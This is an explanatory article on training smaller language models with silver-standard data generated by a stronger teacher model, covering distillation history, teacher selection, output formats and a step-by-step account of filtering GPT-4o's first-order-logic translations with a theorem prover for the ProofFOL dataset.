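# Silver-standard training data from a stronger model: generating it, filtering it and limiting what the student inherits

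## What silver-standard data is and where its labels come from

Silver-standard data is machine-learning training data in which an automatic system wrote the labels or answers and automatic checks accepted them. Today that system is usually a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. In gold-standard data, people wrote or checked every label, which takes time and money, and for some tasks few people have the skill. For *Strategies for Improving NL-to-FOL Translation with LLMs*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2024) needed English passages with translations into logical formulas. They found only one collection annotated by people, FOLIO, which has about a thousand examples. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o translate more passages, and the set that passed their checks, ProofFOL, has 10,424 examples.

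A teacher model, also called the generator, writes the answers, and developers train a student model on them. The student is usually smaller and weaker than the teacher. Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. Some teachers also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before the final answer, and the student can learn to reproduce both.

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): developers take an existing model and train it further to reproduce given answers to given prompts. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the typical objective as minimising cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable the model finds the given answer. For a prompt x and an answer made up of the tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ to yₙ, it is

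loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token after the ones before it. Every token of the answer enters the sum in the same way, whether it carries the logic of the answer or only a turn of phrase. Training therefore pushes the student towards the teacher's wording as well as towards its solutions.

### A prompt, an output and a check

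Suppose a prompt contains the sentences "All rabbits have fur" and "Bo is a rabbit", together with the statement "Bo has fur", and asks for a translation of all three into first-order logic. The teacher writes:

```
∀x (Rabbit(x) → Fur(x))
Rabbit(bo)
Fur(bo)
```

A parser first checks whether each line follows the grammar of the formal language. A theorem prover then checks whether the third line can be proved from the other two. It can, so the prover returns True. The dataset that supplied the sentences also gives True as the correct verdict on "Bo has fur". Because the verdicts match, the example goes into the training set without anyone having looked at the formulas.

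The parser and the prover are formal checkers, programs that apply exact rules to an output. Test suites check computer code in the same way, and proof assistants check mathematical proofs. The comparison with the stored verdict is a test of label agreement, which keeps an example only if the answer derived from it matches a trusted label or an independent answer. Here the trusted label belongs to the statement about Bo. There was no trusted translation to compare with, so the evidence that the translation is right is indirect.

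### From a vote among taggers to a single strong model

The term "silver standard" goes back to biomedical text mining around 2010. Researchers in that field build taggers, programs that mark the names of genes, diseases or species in scientific articles, and need labelled text to train and test them. Gold-standard collections contained a few thousand documents at most. The European CALBC project tried to build a corpus without human annotators. In *CALBC silver standard corpus*, Rebholz-Schuhmann, Yepes and colleagues (2010) merged the output of several existing taggers by voting and called the result a "silver standard" corpus.

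*The CALBC Silver Standard Corpus for Biomedical Named Entities*, a 2010 conference paper by Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, describes the vote. Four taggers annotated 150,000 Medline abstracts on immunology. Instead of relying on human judgement, the project accepted an annotation when at least two taggers had marked the same stretch of text, or nearly the same. For example, "lung cancer" inside "rare lung cancer" counted as a match. The taggers processed text in different ways but drew on the same reference lists of genes, species and diseases, so a mistake in a shared list could get two votes as easily as a correct entry could.

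The project compared each tagger with the merged corpus using the F-measure, which combines the share of a tagger's annotations that match the corpus with the share of the corpus's annotations that the tagger finds. The four taggers scored between 0.66 and 0.80 on diseases and between 0.52 and 0.62 on genes and proteins. These scores measure agreement with the vote, which could itself be wrong. Years later, *Overview of DrugProt task at BioCreative VII* called the quality of the corpus unclear because there was no gold standard to test the taggers against.

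*Assessment of NER solutions against the first and second CALBC Silver Standard* (Rebholz-Schuhmann, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2011) reports on an open challenge with a corpus of 100,000 abstracts and 1,121,705 silver annotations. Outside groups could train a system on the silver labels or submit one they already had. Two systems trained on the silver labels came first, with average F-measures of 86% and 85%, while the best of the taggers that had produced the labels reached 76%. A third system with the same kind of training managed only 58%. The organisers concluded that one trained classifier could replace a complex set of annotation tools. In the terms of later work on distillation, a student had learned to imitate a committee of teachers. Its high score measures how well it imitated them and doesn't show whether their labels were correct.

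Large language models made the committee unnecessary. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 tasks written by people and prompted OpenAI's GPT-3 to generate about 52,000 more, with inputs and answers. Filters removed near-duplicates and malformed entries but did not test whether answers were right, and when one author reviewed 200 examples by hand, only 54% were valid in every part. GPT-3 was both teacher and student, and training on its own examples still raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9 on a measure of overlap with reference answers. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used separate models for the two roles. The team paid less than $500 for 52,000 examples from a stronger OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and fine-tuned Meta's much smaller LLaMA 7B on them. In a blind comparison by five of the team, the student won 90 times and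 the teacher 89. In 2025 DeepSeek-AI added large-scale correctness checks for *DeepSeek-R1*, sampling several answers to each reasoning prompt and keeping only the correct ones (rejection sampling). It checked answers with fixed rules or had another model compare them with known answers. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples, and the company added about 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other general tasks. It then trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on the collection. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the project reported that these students outperformed its attempts to train small models directly by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward).

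*FineInstructions* (2026) still uses the term "silver-standard data", though its data comes from a single model, Llama-3.3 70B Instruct. It uses that model's outputs to train smaller models for the separate steps of a larger data pipeline. Silver-standard data is most attractive where ordinary training data hardly exists. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned the scientific programming language Form from 4,633 verified examples. It beat a model with 756 billion parameters by more than 20 percentage points. However, the larger model was given only a short description of the syntax, and the comparison leaves out the leading proprietary models.

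### The logic behind the example

First-order logic turns sentences into formulas that a program can process. A predicate stands for a property or a relation and has a fixed number of places, called its arity. Rabbit(x) has one place and Chases(x, y) has two. A constant such as bo names one individual, and a variable such as x can stand for any of them. Quantifiers specify how many individuals a formula covers, with ∀x meaning "for every x" and ∃x meaning "there is at least one x". The connectives are ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then").

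The premises are the statements an argument starts from, and the conclusion is the statement being tested. Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every possible situation where all the premises are true. This can hold even when a premise is actually false. If somebody breeds a hairless rabbit, the first premise about rabbits becomes false, but the premises still entail "Bo has fur".

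This definition gives three labels. A conclusion is True if the premises entail it, False if they entail its negation, and Unknown ("Uncertain" in some datasets) if they entail neither. Given that all rabbits have fur and that Bo is a rabbit, "Bo has fur" is True, "Bo has no fur" is False and "Bo is white" is Unknown. The Unknown label requires the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the premises does not count as false.

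A theorem prover is a program that searches for a proof of entailment. Prover9, the one behind ProofFOL, can do so by contradiction:

1. It rewrites "if x is a rabbit, x has fur" as "x is not a rabbit, or x has fur".
2. It adds the opposite of the conclusion, ¬Fur(bo), to the premises.
3. It puts bo in the place of x, which gives "Bo is not a rabbit, or Bo has fur".
4. The premise Rabbit(bo) rules out the first half, so Fur(bo) remains, and this contradicts ¬Fur(bo).

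The premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true, so the premises entail the conclusion. The prover has to run the same search on the negated conclusion to separate False from Unknown. No method can decide entailment for every set of first-order formulas, and in practice provers work within a time limit, so "Unknown" can also mean that the search ended without a proof. Contradictory premises are another problem because they entail every conclusion.

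The prover receives only the formulas, not the English. Syntax errors, such as a missing bracket or a variable without a quantifier, stop it, but Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* that errors of meaning do not. Thatikonda and colleagues (2024) give a typical example, in which a model translates "All rabbits have fur" with the wrong quantifier. In the notation used here, the result is ∃x (Rabbit(x) → Fur(x)). This formula is grammatical, but it requires only that there be something that has fur if it is a rabbit. Any tortoise makes it true, because in this logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition counts as true.

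With the faulty formula as a premise, "Bo has fur" no longer follows. The prover returns Unknown, which doesn't match the stored label of True, so the filter discards the example. If the statement under test were "Bo is a rabbit", the second premise alone would prove it. The labels would then match, and the faulty translation would enter the training set. A wrong example that passes the filter is called a false accept.

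### What a student can inherit

False accepts are one way a teacher's faults reach a student. They put wrong answers into the training data, such as a mistranslated quantifier, a false fact or a program with a bug. A correctness check can detect these mistakes if they change the result it computes. A student can still improve when some of its training answers are wrong. Self-Instruct improved GPT-3 with data in which 42% of the outputs were not acceptable responses. Wang and colleagues suggest that even the faulty examples, most of them partly right or at least in the correct format, gave useful guidance on following instructions. This is less reassuring for a model that translates into logic, since a formula in the correct format with one wrong quantifier is useless.

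Checking answers for correctness does not remove the generator's surface habits, since a short correct answer and a long one both pass. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and traced this to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. Other habits are visible only in the data as a whole. When GPT-3 generated exercises in finding grammatical errors, most of its sentences had none, and a student could learn from such a set that "no error" is the safe reply. A regularity like this, which comes from the generator or the filter and has no basis in the task, is a spurious pattern. Thatikonda and colleagues mixed the human-made FOLIO examples into their training data because they feared that the student would overfit to spurious patterns in GPT-4o's translations. Developers can also filter answers by their form, but only for habits they have already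 noticed. DeepSeek-AI, for instance, removed reasoning traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs.

A student can also inherit behavioural traits unrelated to the task. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes experiments on subliminal learning, in which a teacher's trait, such as a liking for owls, passed to a student through data with no visible connection to it. A correctness check cannot detect such a trait, because every answer in the data may be right.

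### The steps of a pipeline

Projects differ in detail, but most of the work falls into seven steps:

1. Prompts: developers collect the inputs, if possible ones with known answers, and write the instructions and worked examples that fix the task and the output format.
2. Generation: the teacher answers each prompt, once or several times.
3. Parsing: a program separates the answer from any surrounding explanation and discards incomplete outputs.
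4. Checking: formal checkers test what remains, and a comparison with trusted labels or independent answers removes mismatches. The share of generated examples that survives all filtering is the retention rate, about 70% for ProofFOL.
5. Selection: developers decide how many of the surviving examples to use and in what mixture, since the filter may have removed more of the hard cases than of the easy ones.
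6. Training: the student learns from the selected examples by supervised fine-tuning, sometimes with gold-standard data mixed in.
7. Testing: developers measure the student on examples that it has not seen, preferably gold-standard ones from another source. A test set from the same teacher would reward imitation, as the CALBC challenge did.

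## Choosing the strong model, the prompts and the output format

### The teacher

Developers often choose the model with the highest benchmark scores as the teacher. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) points out that they are treating those scores as a proxy for the quality of the data the model generates. The OpenThoughts project, which builds open training data for reasoning models, tested this assumption in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025). The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. In most of them, they generated 31,600 examples with each strategy, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on those examples and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, programming and science.

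Their usual teacher was DeepSeek-R1. When they switched to QwQ-32B, a model about a twentieth of its size, the student's average rose from 42.3 to 44.2 with programming questions and from 41.6 to 44.2 with mathematics questions. Yet R1 is the stronger model overall, averaging 65.3 on twelve benchmarks against 64.2 for QwQ-32B.

The scores by subject make this result less surprising. R1's lead comes mainly from science, including a score of 92.3 against 69.9 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. QwQ-32B equals or beats R1 on the three mathematics benchmarks in the experiments, and leads by 88.6 to 75.2 on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. When both models answered science questions, the student trained on R1's answers scored slightly higher on the science benchmarks (49.0 against 48.0) but lower overall. A teacher's score on the target task may therefore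 be a better basis for choosing it than its overall average.

Even a teacher's score on the task can be a poor guide to how well it trains a student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers answer the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's answers. The highest-scoring teacher was not the best one for any of the five students, though it was never more than about three points behind the best. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team (2026) compared newer teachers on questions that require close reading of a long document.

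| Test and student | Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues: mathematics, Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 50.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 47.3 |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 40.7 |
| | QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 52.0 |
| | Qwen-3-8B | 82.5 | 52.0 |
| | Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 35.2 |
| AllSpark Team: long documents, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Kimi-K3 | 27.0 | 19.7 |
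| | Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9 | 22.8 |
| | GLM-5.2 | 20.9 | 19.8 |

All three teachers improved the AllSpark student, which started at 13.7. Reinforcement learning then almost closed the gap between the students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8, which reached 24.5 and 24.6. But Qwen3.8's student stayed ahead by 13.8 to 9.1 on a related benchmark further from the training data. Sometimes the choice of teacher hardly matters. In *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026), replacing DeepSeek-V3.2 with the newer V4-Flash raised a student's average from 80.6% to 81.0% in single runs.

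A stronger model is not always a better teacher, and one reason is style. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on programming answers from GPT-OSS-120B, and the student's score on the programming benchmark OJBench fell from 18.8 to 8.7. Fine-tuning also pushes the student towards the teacher's connecting words, such as "wait" and "but", which can disrupt the way it already reasons. Huang and colleagues then had the two models take turns writing each answer, with the teacher supplying the solution steps and the student supplying the connecting text and the final answer. Training on these mixed answers raised the score to 25.4. They expect less trouble with a student that has had no reasoning training, since it has fewer habits to overwrite.

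Choosing a teacher from the student's own model family may reduce the mismatch. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) reports poor transfer between families for students of about a billion parameters or fewer. But Yang and colleagues found no reliable rule for choosing a teacher by family or size. Their Llama student learned most from a small Qwen model and almost as much from R1.

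They propose a measure that compares each candidate's answers with the student's own predictions. For every token in a teacher's answer, the student gives a probability p and a rank r, where r = 1 means that it considers no other token more likely. The rank-surprisal ratio of an answer is

RSR = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / (−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ)

and lower is better. Take three single tokens as an illustration. A token with probability 0.9 and rank 1 has a ratio of 9.5, and the student has little to learn from it. A token with probability 0.001 and rank 200 has a ratio of 29 and is too foreign. A token with probability 0.1 and rank 2 has a ratio of only 0.9, because it is new to the student but close to what it might have written. Across the 11 teachers the measure had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' later scores, though only in mathematics. *From Weeks to Hours*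 (2026) recommends a cheaper rule, which is to pick the teacher whose answers have the lowest average loss on their first tokens under the untrained student. That rule rewards familiarity alone, and Yang and colleagues found familiarity unreliable when they measured it over whole answers.

If the outputs will be filtered, a small pilot can also show how many are likely to pass. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) sampled four answers per item from two candidate teachers and chose the one that produced at least one correct answer for 91.9% of the items, compared with 79.3% for the other. Newer versions of a model need testing too, because they can perform worse. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed fewer tasks than the older Gemini 3 Pro on four of six test websites,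 with the rate on one falling from 78.0% to 45.4%. The pilot is also the time to check the teacher for unwanted traits, since even correct answers can pass them on to the student.

### The prompts

Prompts can come from an existing collection, or a model can invent them. Existing questions often come with trusted answers, which can be used to test label agreement. If the teacher supplies the answer to an invented question, agreement proves little. In the translation task, for example, a teacher that wrote the passage, the verdict and the formulas could make the same mistake in all three.

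Questions written by a model can be as good for training as questions written by people. Guha and colleagues compared 27 sources of programming questions, 21 of mathematics and 14 of science. Students averaged 58.8 on mathematics with the best model-written mathematics source and 58.5 with the best human-written one. The particular source mattered much more, as the best and worst programming sources differed by 17.2 points on the overall average. However, R1 wrote new answers to all the questions, even those that already had one, so the comparison leaves out the main advantage of trusted labels. The project later dropped answer filtering because no filter clearly beat keeping every answer.

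Having a model write the source documents as well is riskier. The AllSpark Team found that such documents were logically simple and very similar to one another, and that students trained on them improved little. The team therefore took real documents, changed the names and numbers in them so that the teacher could not answer from memory, and had a model write questions about the altered text.

The two OpenThoughts studies disagree on how many sources to use. In the 2025 study, the two best programming sources gave an average of 41.3, against 36.4 for a mixture of sixteen, and a single source was best for mathematics. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 sources of tasks for agents, models that carry out work on a computer over many steps. Mixing the top four gave an average of 18.2, against 16.7 for the best source alone. That source consisted of software repairs,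 and its student did well on a benchmark of such repairs but solved only 4.5% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers a wider range of computer work. The mixture raised this to 8.2%. So a narrow task may need only one or two good sources, while a student that has to handle varied work benefits from more. Raoof and colleagues also had models rewrite the tasks to make them harder or add constraints, but no version reliably beat the originals.

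Selecting hard questions helped in both studies. When Guha and colleagues kept the mathematics questions to which GPT-4.1-mini gave the longest answers, the student averaged 41.9, against 35.2 for a random selection. If wrong answers are filtered out, the teacher must generate more answers to hard questions for each one kept, because it fails them more often. In one of the project's collections, R1 solved over 75% of the questions that another model had rated easiest and less than 57% of those rated hardest.

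Developers can also ask the strong model for several answers to each question. Guha and colleagues tried one, four and sixteen answers per question, keeping the total at 31,600 examples, so more answers meant fewer different questions. In science, with exact duplicates removed, the score was 36.2 with sixteen answers per question and 35.0 with one. In mathematics, one answer was better, scoring 41.7 against 40.1 for sixteen. They chose sixteen anyway because it let them expand a limited supply of questions at least 16-fold, and the final dataset has 1.2 million examples.

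When the correct answers are known, repeated sampling can also keep hard items in the data. After its pilot, the study of procedures resampled the unsolved items, with up to 64 samples per round, and eventually had a correct answer for 1,363 of 1,373 items. But each extra attempt is another chance to reach the right label through wrong reasoning, and that risk is considerable when the only labels are True, False and Unknown.

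### The output format

An automatic check must find the teacher's answer before it can test whether that answer is correct. *Compress-Distill* (Griot, Scotti and Abraham, 2026) searches the teacher's output for an answer that is in a box, follows a marker such as "####" or follows the words "the answer is". If this fails, it looks for a number, a letter or a truth value. It then compares the extracted answer with the stored one and samples again if the two differ.

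If the format is wrong, correct work counts as a failure. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus often left out the tags that mark a passage as Python code, so the OpenThoughts evaluation software found no program to run, and the model scored 0.8 on LiveCodeBench. The student trained on its programming answers averaged 0.5 on programming, presumably because it had learned to leave out the tags too. Scores also depend on the program that extracts the answers. One OpenThoughts student scored 55.0 on a mathematics benchmark with one extractor and 82.2 with another.

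Current models can usually produce simple structured output. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), one 8-billion-parameter teacher produced usable JSON for 396 of 401 articles, and another did so for all 401.

Logical formulas need stricter rules, such as one formula per line, in the order of the sentences, with a fixed set of symbols and a label on the conclusion. Names also have to match across formulas. If the teacher writes Fur(x) in a premise and HasFur(bo) in the conclusion, both lines parse, but the prover treats the predicates as unrelated and returns Unknown. Prompting the teacher to list its predicates and their arities first lets a program check every formula against the list.

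### How much of the reasoning to keep

Long reasoning traces take a lot of compute to train on, and they teach the student to write long answers. To measure what is lost by shortening them, Griot and colleagues collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two teachers and had two other models rewrite them to between 8.6% and 21% of their original length. They then trained four students on the different versions.

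The full traces gave the most accurate student in every comparison. A 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6% with full traces from Qwen3.5-397B, and 83.4% and 81.7% with the two shortened versions. A 20-billion-parameter student with the other teacher lost about seven points when the traces were shortened. The short versions used 12–30% of the training tokens and made the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter. Cutting off the original traces at the same length usually gave worse results than rewriting them, especially with smaller students. Training on final answers alone was worst. The 9-billion-parameter student reached 78.1% at best, and in another run it kept generating text up to the length limit on almost every question.

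Cruder methods lower the student's scores more than rewriting does. When Guha and colleagues removed the passages in which the teacher reconsiders its work, the average trace shrank from about 11,600 tokens to 330, and the student's average score fell from 51.4 to 26.3. Their tests included difficult competition mathematics, whereas Griot and colleagues relied largely on multiple-choice questions and school arithmetic, so the losses from rewriting may not stay modest on harder problems.

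In the study of web agents, giving the teacher a smaller reasoning budget raised its success rate on all six websites, possibly because long deliberation led to mistakes in carrying out the task.

### When distillation pays

A teacher is worth the expense if it adds something the available labels don't provide. In *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this with Tulu 3, a collection of 939,000 instructions with answers. They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the data as the teacher. They then compared students fine-tuned on the supplied answers with students that also learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, partly on text the students had written themselves.

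With 10,000 examples, distillation raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter student from 42.6 to 44.7. With 150,000 examples, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, 50.6 to 49.8, and with the full dataset the two were level. The text reports gains of up to 5 points, but in the detailed results distillation's average is never more than 2.4 points ahead. Training on answers sampled from the teacher, which is closest to the usual silver-standard method, gave 50.5 on the full dataset, about a point less than training on the supplied answers.

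This teacher had been trained on the same examples as its students, so it could add little once the students had trained on most of those examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had much broader training, the student gained about 4 points even with the full dataset.

The benefit was largest for small students with few labelled examples. On a set of difficult school science questions with about 1,100 training examples, a student with 1 billion parameters scored 26.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. It scored 70.3% when it was first trained on 100,000 model-generated questions and answers and then distilled on the original examples. On translation from Assamese, the same method improved this student's score by more than 10 points but the 8-billion-parameter model's by less than one. Translation into logic has so few human annotations that it resembles these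 cases more than it resembles Tulu 3.

### Permission and access

A provider's terms can rule out a teacher that would otherwise be suitable. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had judged it a breach of their terms of service to train directly competing models on their models' outputs. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, separates such "adversarial distillation" from authorised uses, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI and others sell distillation tools to business customers. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a long-standing grey area between the two, in which its author's institute, Ai2, distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. Models with downloadable weights can avoid the problem if their licence is permissive, like QwQ-32B's Apache 2.0 licence.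 They also let developers collect the full reasoning trace. If a provider hides the trace, only the visible solution is available, and *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) explores distillation under that limit. Even visible traces may be less useful than they look, since *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way for providers to generate traces that preserve the teacher's accuracy but make students trained on them perform worse.

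## Filtering with a theorem prover and known answers: ProofFOL step by step

ProofFOL's problems came from ProofWriter, a dataset for testing deductive reasoning. Each problem has a set of English premises, a conclusion and a label of True, False or Unknown, but no formulas. The sentences follow templates, so they are short and plain, such as "All red people are young". According to *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025), template-based datasets are easy to enlarge but often lack diversity. Plain sentences helped here because GPT-4o was likely to translate most of them correctly and the labels could expose many of its failures.

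Thatikonda and colleagues, who released ProofFOL in September 2024, drew 15,000 training problems at random from the version of ProofWriter that uses the open-world assumption, with a fair balance of the three labels. They used only the hardest group, which has a reasoning depth of 5, meaning that the longest chains of inference take five steps. An average problem in ProofFOL has about 20 statements, and one bad formula in the chain that leads to the conclusion can change the verdict.

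### The prompt

GPT-4o received a few-shot prompt, which is an instruction accompanied by worked examples. The instruction cast it as an expert in theorem provers and asked for a list of predicates, followed by a formula for every sentence. For the passage about Bo the rabbit, the required output would look like this:

```
Predicates:
Rabbit(x) ::: x is a rabbit
Fur(x) ::: x has fur

Premises:
∀x (Rabbit(x) → Fur(x)) ::: All rabbits have fur.
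Rabbit(bo) ::: Bo is a rabbit.

Conclusion:
Fur(bo) ::: Bo has fur.
```

The list of predicates gives GPT-4o a fixed vocabulary for the formulas that follow. The copy of each sentence after the colons lets a program match the sentence to its formula. Thatikonda and colleagues later deleted the predicate descriptions from the dataset because they were harder to verify.

The group chose the demonstrations by testing several combinations on a small scale with GPT-4o and keeping the one with the fewest formatting and translation problems. They mention two examples per prompt in the main text of the 2024 paper, but in the appendix they print only one and report that using two brought no improvement in a test on 50 problems. Instead, they made sure that the one example covered every logical operator, especially negation.

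That example contains mistakes. Its English passage includes the sentence "If Anne is quiet then Anne is red", but the sample answer translates the conclusion as "Anne is *not* red". A second rule has the same fault. The group presumably added the negations to the answer and forgot to change the passage. The answer also splits "Young, green people are rough" into two rules, one for all young people and one for all green people, and it writes Quite(Anne) although the list of predicates has Quiet(x). The prompt that the group printed in 2026 has the right spelling and the right rule about young, green people, but its negations still don't match the passage. GPT-4o seems to have rarely, if ever, copied these mistakes, since a later check by hand found few errors. A weaker teacher might have copied more of them.

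### Parsing and the syntax check

GPT-4o often added things the prompt hadn't asked for, such as line numbers, an explanation of the task before the translation, or a solution to the problem after it. Thatikonda and colleagues extracted the formulas with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. A program then matched the formulas to the input sentences and discarded outputs with missing or surplus text. The researchers had capped each output at 1,000 tokens. For an average problem, that leaves about 50 tokens per statement, including the copied sentence and a share of the predicate list, so the outputs for some of the longest passages may have reached the limit before they were complete.

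The surviving formulas went to Prover9 through NLTK, a Python library for processing language. The software first parses each formula into a tree and reports an error if the formula breaks the grammar. In the tree for ∀x (Rabbit(x) → Fur(x)), the quantifier is at the top, the arrow is below it and the two predicates are at the ends of the branches. The software then rewrites the trees of the valid formulas into a simpler form, in which the prover searches for contradictions. One step of this rewriting, skolemization, removes the quantifier ∃ by introducing new names. For example, ∃x Rabbit(x) ("there is a rabbit") becomes Rabbit(c), where c is a new name for that rabbit.

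When the group looked through the errors, they found that the parser was rejecting some formulas only because of its own narrow grammar. They extended it in three ways:

- It now decodes Unicode symbols such as ∀ and ¬. Prover9's own notation uses ordinary keyboard characters.
- It accepts quantifiers that do not come in the expected order.
- It accepts the negation of a whole formula, as in ¬(Rabbit(bo) ∧ Fur(bo)), and not just of a single predicate.

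Changes like these keep good data at little risk, provided that the extended parser gives each formula its intended meaning. They also affect what the student is trained on, because a parser that rejects every negated compound formula removes that construction from the training set, however well the teacher handles it.

### Comparing the verdicts

For each problem that got this far, Prover9 returned True, False or Unknown, or None if an error occurred. The group kept the problem if this result matched ProofWriter's label. Of the 15,000 problems, 10,424 (69.5%) passed every stage.

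| Stage | What it removes | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | Explanations and line numbers; outputs with missing or surplus formulas | Complete outputs with faulty grammar |
| Syntax check | Formulas that the prover cannot read | Grammatical formulas with the wrong meaning |
| Label comparison | Translations that lead to the wrong verdict | Wrong formulas that leave the verdict unchanged |

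Losses at the three stages need different remedies. A better prompt or a more tolerant search pattern can recover a translation that failed on format, and a wider grammar can recover one that the parser wrongly rejected. A mismatch with the label usually means that the teacher mistranslated a sentence, so only a new translation will help. The label comparison works on whole problems, so a single mistake discards about 20 translated statements, most of them probably correct.

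In January 2026, Thatikonda and colleagues added a check of the finished data. They read 50 surviving problems containing 1,018 statements and found 22 errors, half of them too minor to affect the meaning. They also used a program to check all the records for predicates with inconsistent arity or near-duplicate names, and it found none.

### Kinds of translation error

The group sorted translation errors by Prover9's feedback or, when it gave none, by reading the formulas. In the 2024 scheme, a formula with a syntactic error breaks the rules of the formal language, while one with a semantic error follows the rules but misstates the English. The formulas below come from the group's examples, some shortened.

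| Class | Error | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic: parsing | Missing quantifier | BerkeleyCollege(x) ∧ ResidentialCollegeAt(x, yaleUniversity) | Nothing specifies which individuals x covers |
| | Bracket error | On(cherry, warningList)) → ¬RedFruit(cherry) | One closing bracket too many |
| | Completion error | ∀x (Athlete(x) → ¬NeverExercises(x)), then a comment in English | The comment is not part of any formula |
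| Syntactic: type | Quantifier location | ∃y (Own(emily, y) ∧ Roommate(y)) → ∃y (Own(emily, y) ∧ …) | The quantifier appears again in the middle |
| | Missing variable | ∀x ∃y (In(indonesia) ∧ Prosecutor(x) ∧ …) | In(indonesia) contains neither x nor y |
| Syntactic: token | Special token | Endowment(yale, 42.3 billion) | The parser cannot read the number |
| | Unknown operator | ∀x (Rating(x, y) ∧ y ≥ 4 → Listed(x)) | The parser has no symbol ≥ |
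| Semantic: sense | Predicate error | ¬Solid2Pointers(jack) ∧ Successful3Pointers(jack) | Two unrelated predicates, where GoodAt would serve for both |
| | Incorrect quantifier | ∃x (FleaBeetle(x) → ¬InFamily(x, chrysomelidae)) | ∃ in place of ∀ |
| | Predicate mismatch | ¬High(newHaven), then Low(towerA) | The prover cannot tell that "low" means "not high" |
| Semantic: arity | Arity error | Sees(tiger, mouse), then Sees(mouse) | The same predicate has two places and then one |
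| | Subject as predicate | Platypus(platypus) ∧ ¬Teeth(platypus) | One word serves as both a property and an individual |

Some of the syntactic errors come from the parser's limits. The formula about Emily is grammatical in ordinary first-order logic, where each half may have its own y, and solvers that handle arithmetic accept "y ≥ 4". A filter built on this parser therefore removes sentences about quantities even when the teacher has translated them correctly. This seldom happens with ProofWriter's statements about furry and green people, but it happens often with FOLIO, which has passages about endowments and ratings.

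Classing arity errors as semantic is awkward, because Prover9 reports an error when a predicate appears with different numbers of arguments. In 2026 the group reclassified both arity errors and the confusion of subject and predicate as syntactic. The semantic class now contains only errors the prover cannot detect, and the group uses the final verdict as a proxy for them. The error counts in the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

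### The first students

In 2024, Thatikonda and colleagues trained two students, Meta's LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B, on ProofFOL. Both models date from 2023, and their scores are now useful mainly for showing what changed with training. The group made three passes through the data using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small number of added ones. The students learned to write the predicates and then the formulas, from which Prover9 derived a verdict. A translation counted as correct if that verdict matched the label.

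The tests used 600 problems from ProofWriter, 500 from ProntoQA and 203 from FOLIO. ProntoQA resembles ProofWriter in structure but uses invented words such as "jumpus", and the students had no training examples from it. For comparison, the group gave models without the students' training two or three worked examples in the prompt. These models included the larger LLaMA-2 70B and Mixtral 8×7B.

| Model | Training or prompt | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | FOLIO |
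|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 70B | Few-shot | 78.3 | 38.8 | 35.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | Few-shot | 85.0 | 13.0 | 42.4 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | Few-shot | 24.7 | 11.4 | 24.1 |
| | 5,000 ProofFOL examples | 53.5 (probably 85.7) | 53.2 | 26.1 |
| | 10,000 ProofFOL examples | 86.3 | 47.8 | 34.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Few-shot | 66.5 | 10.8 | 36.0 |
| | 5,000 ProofFOL examples | 98.2 | 78.6 | 26.1 |
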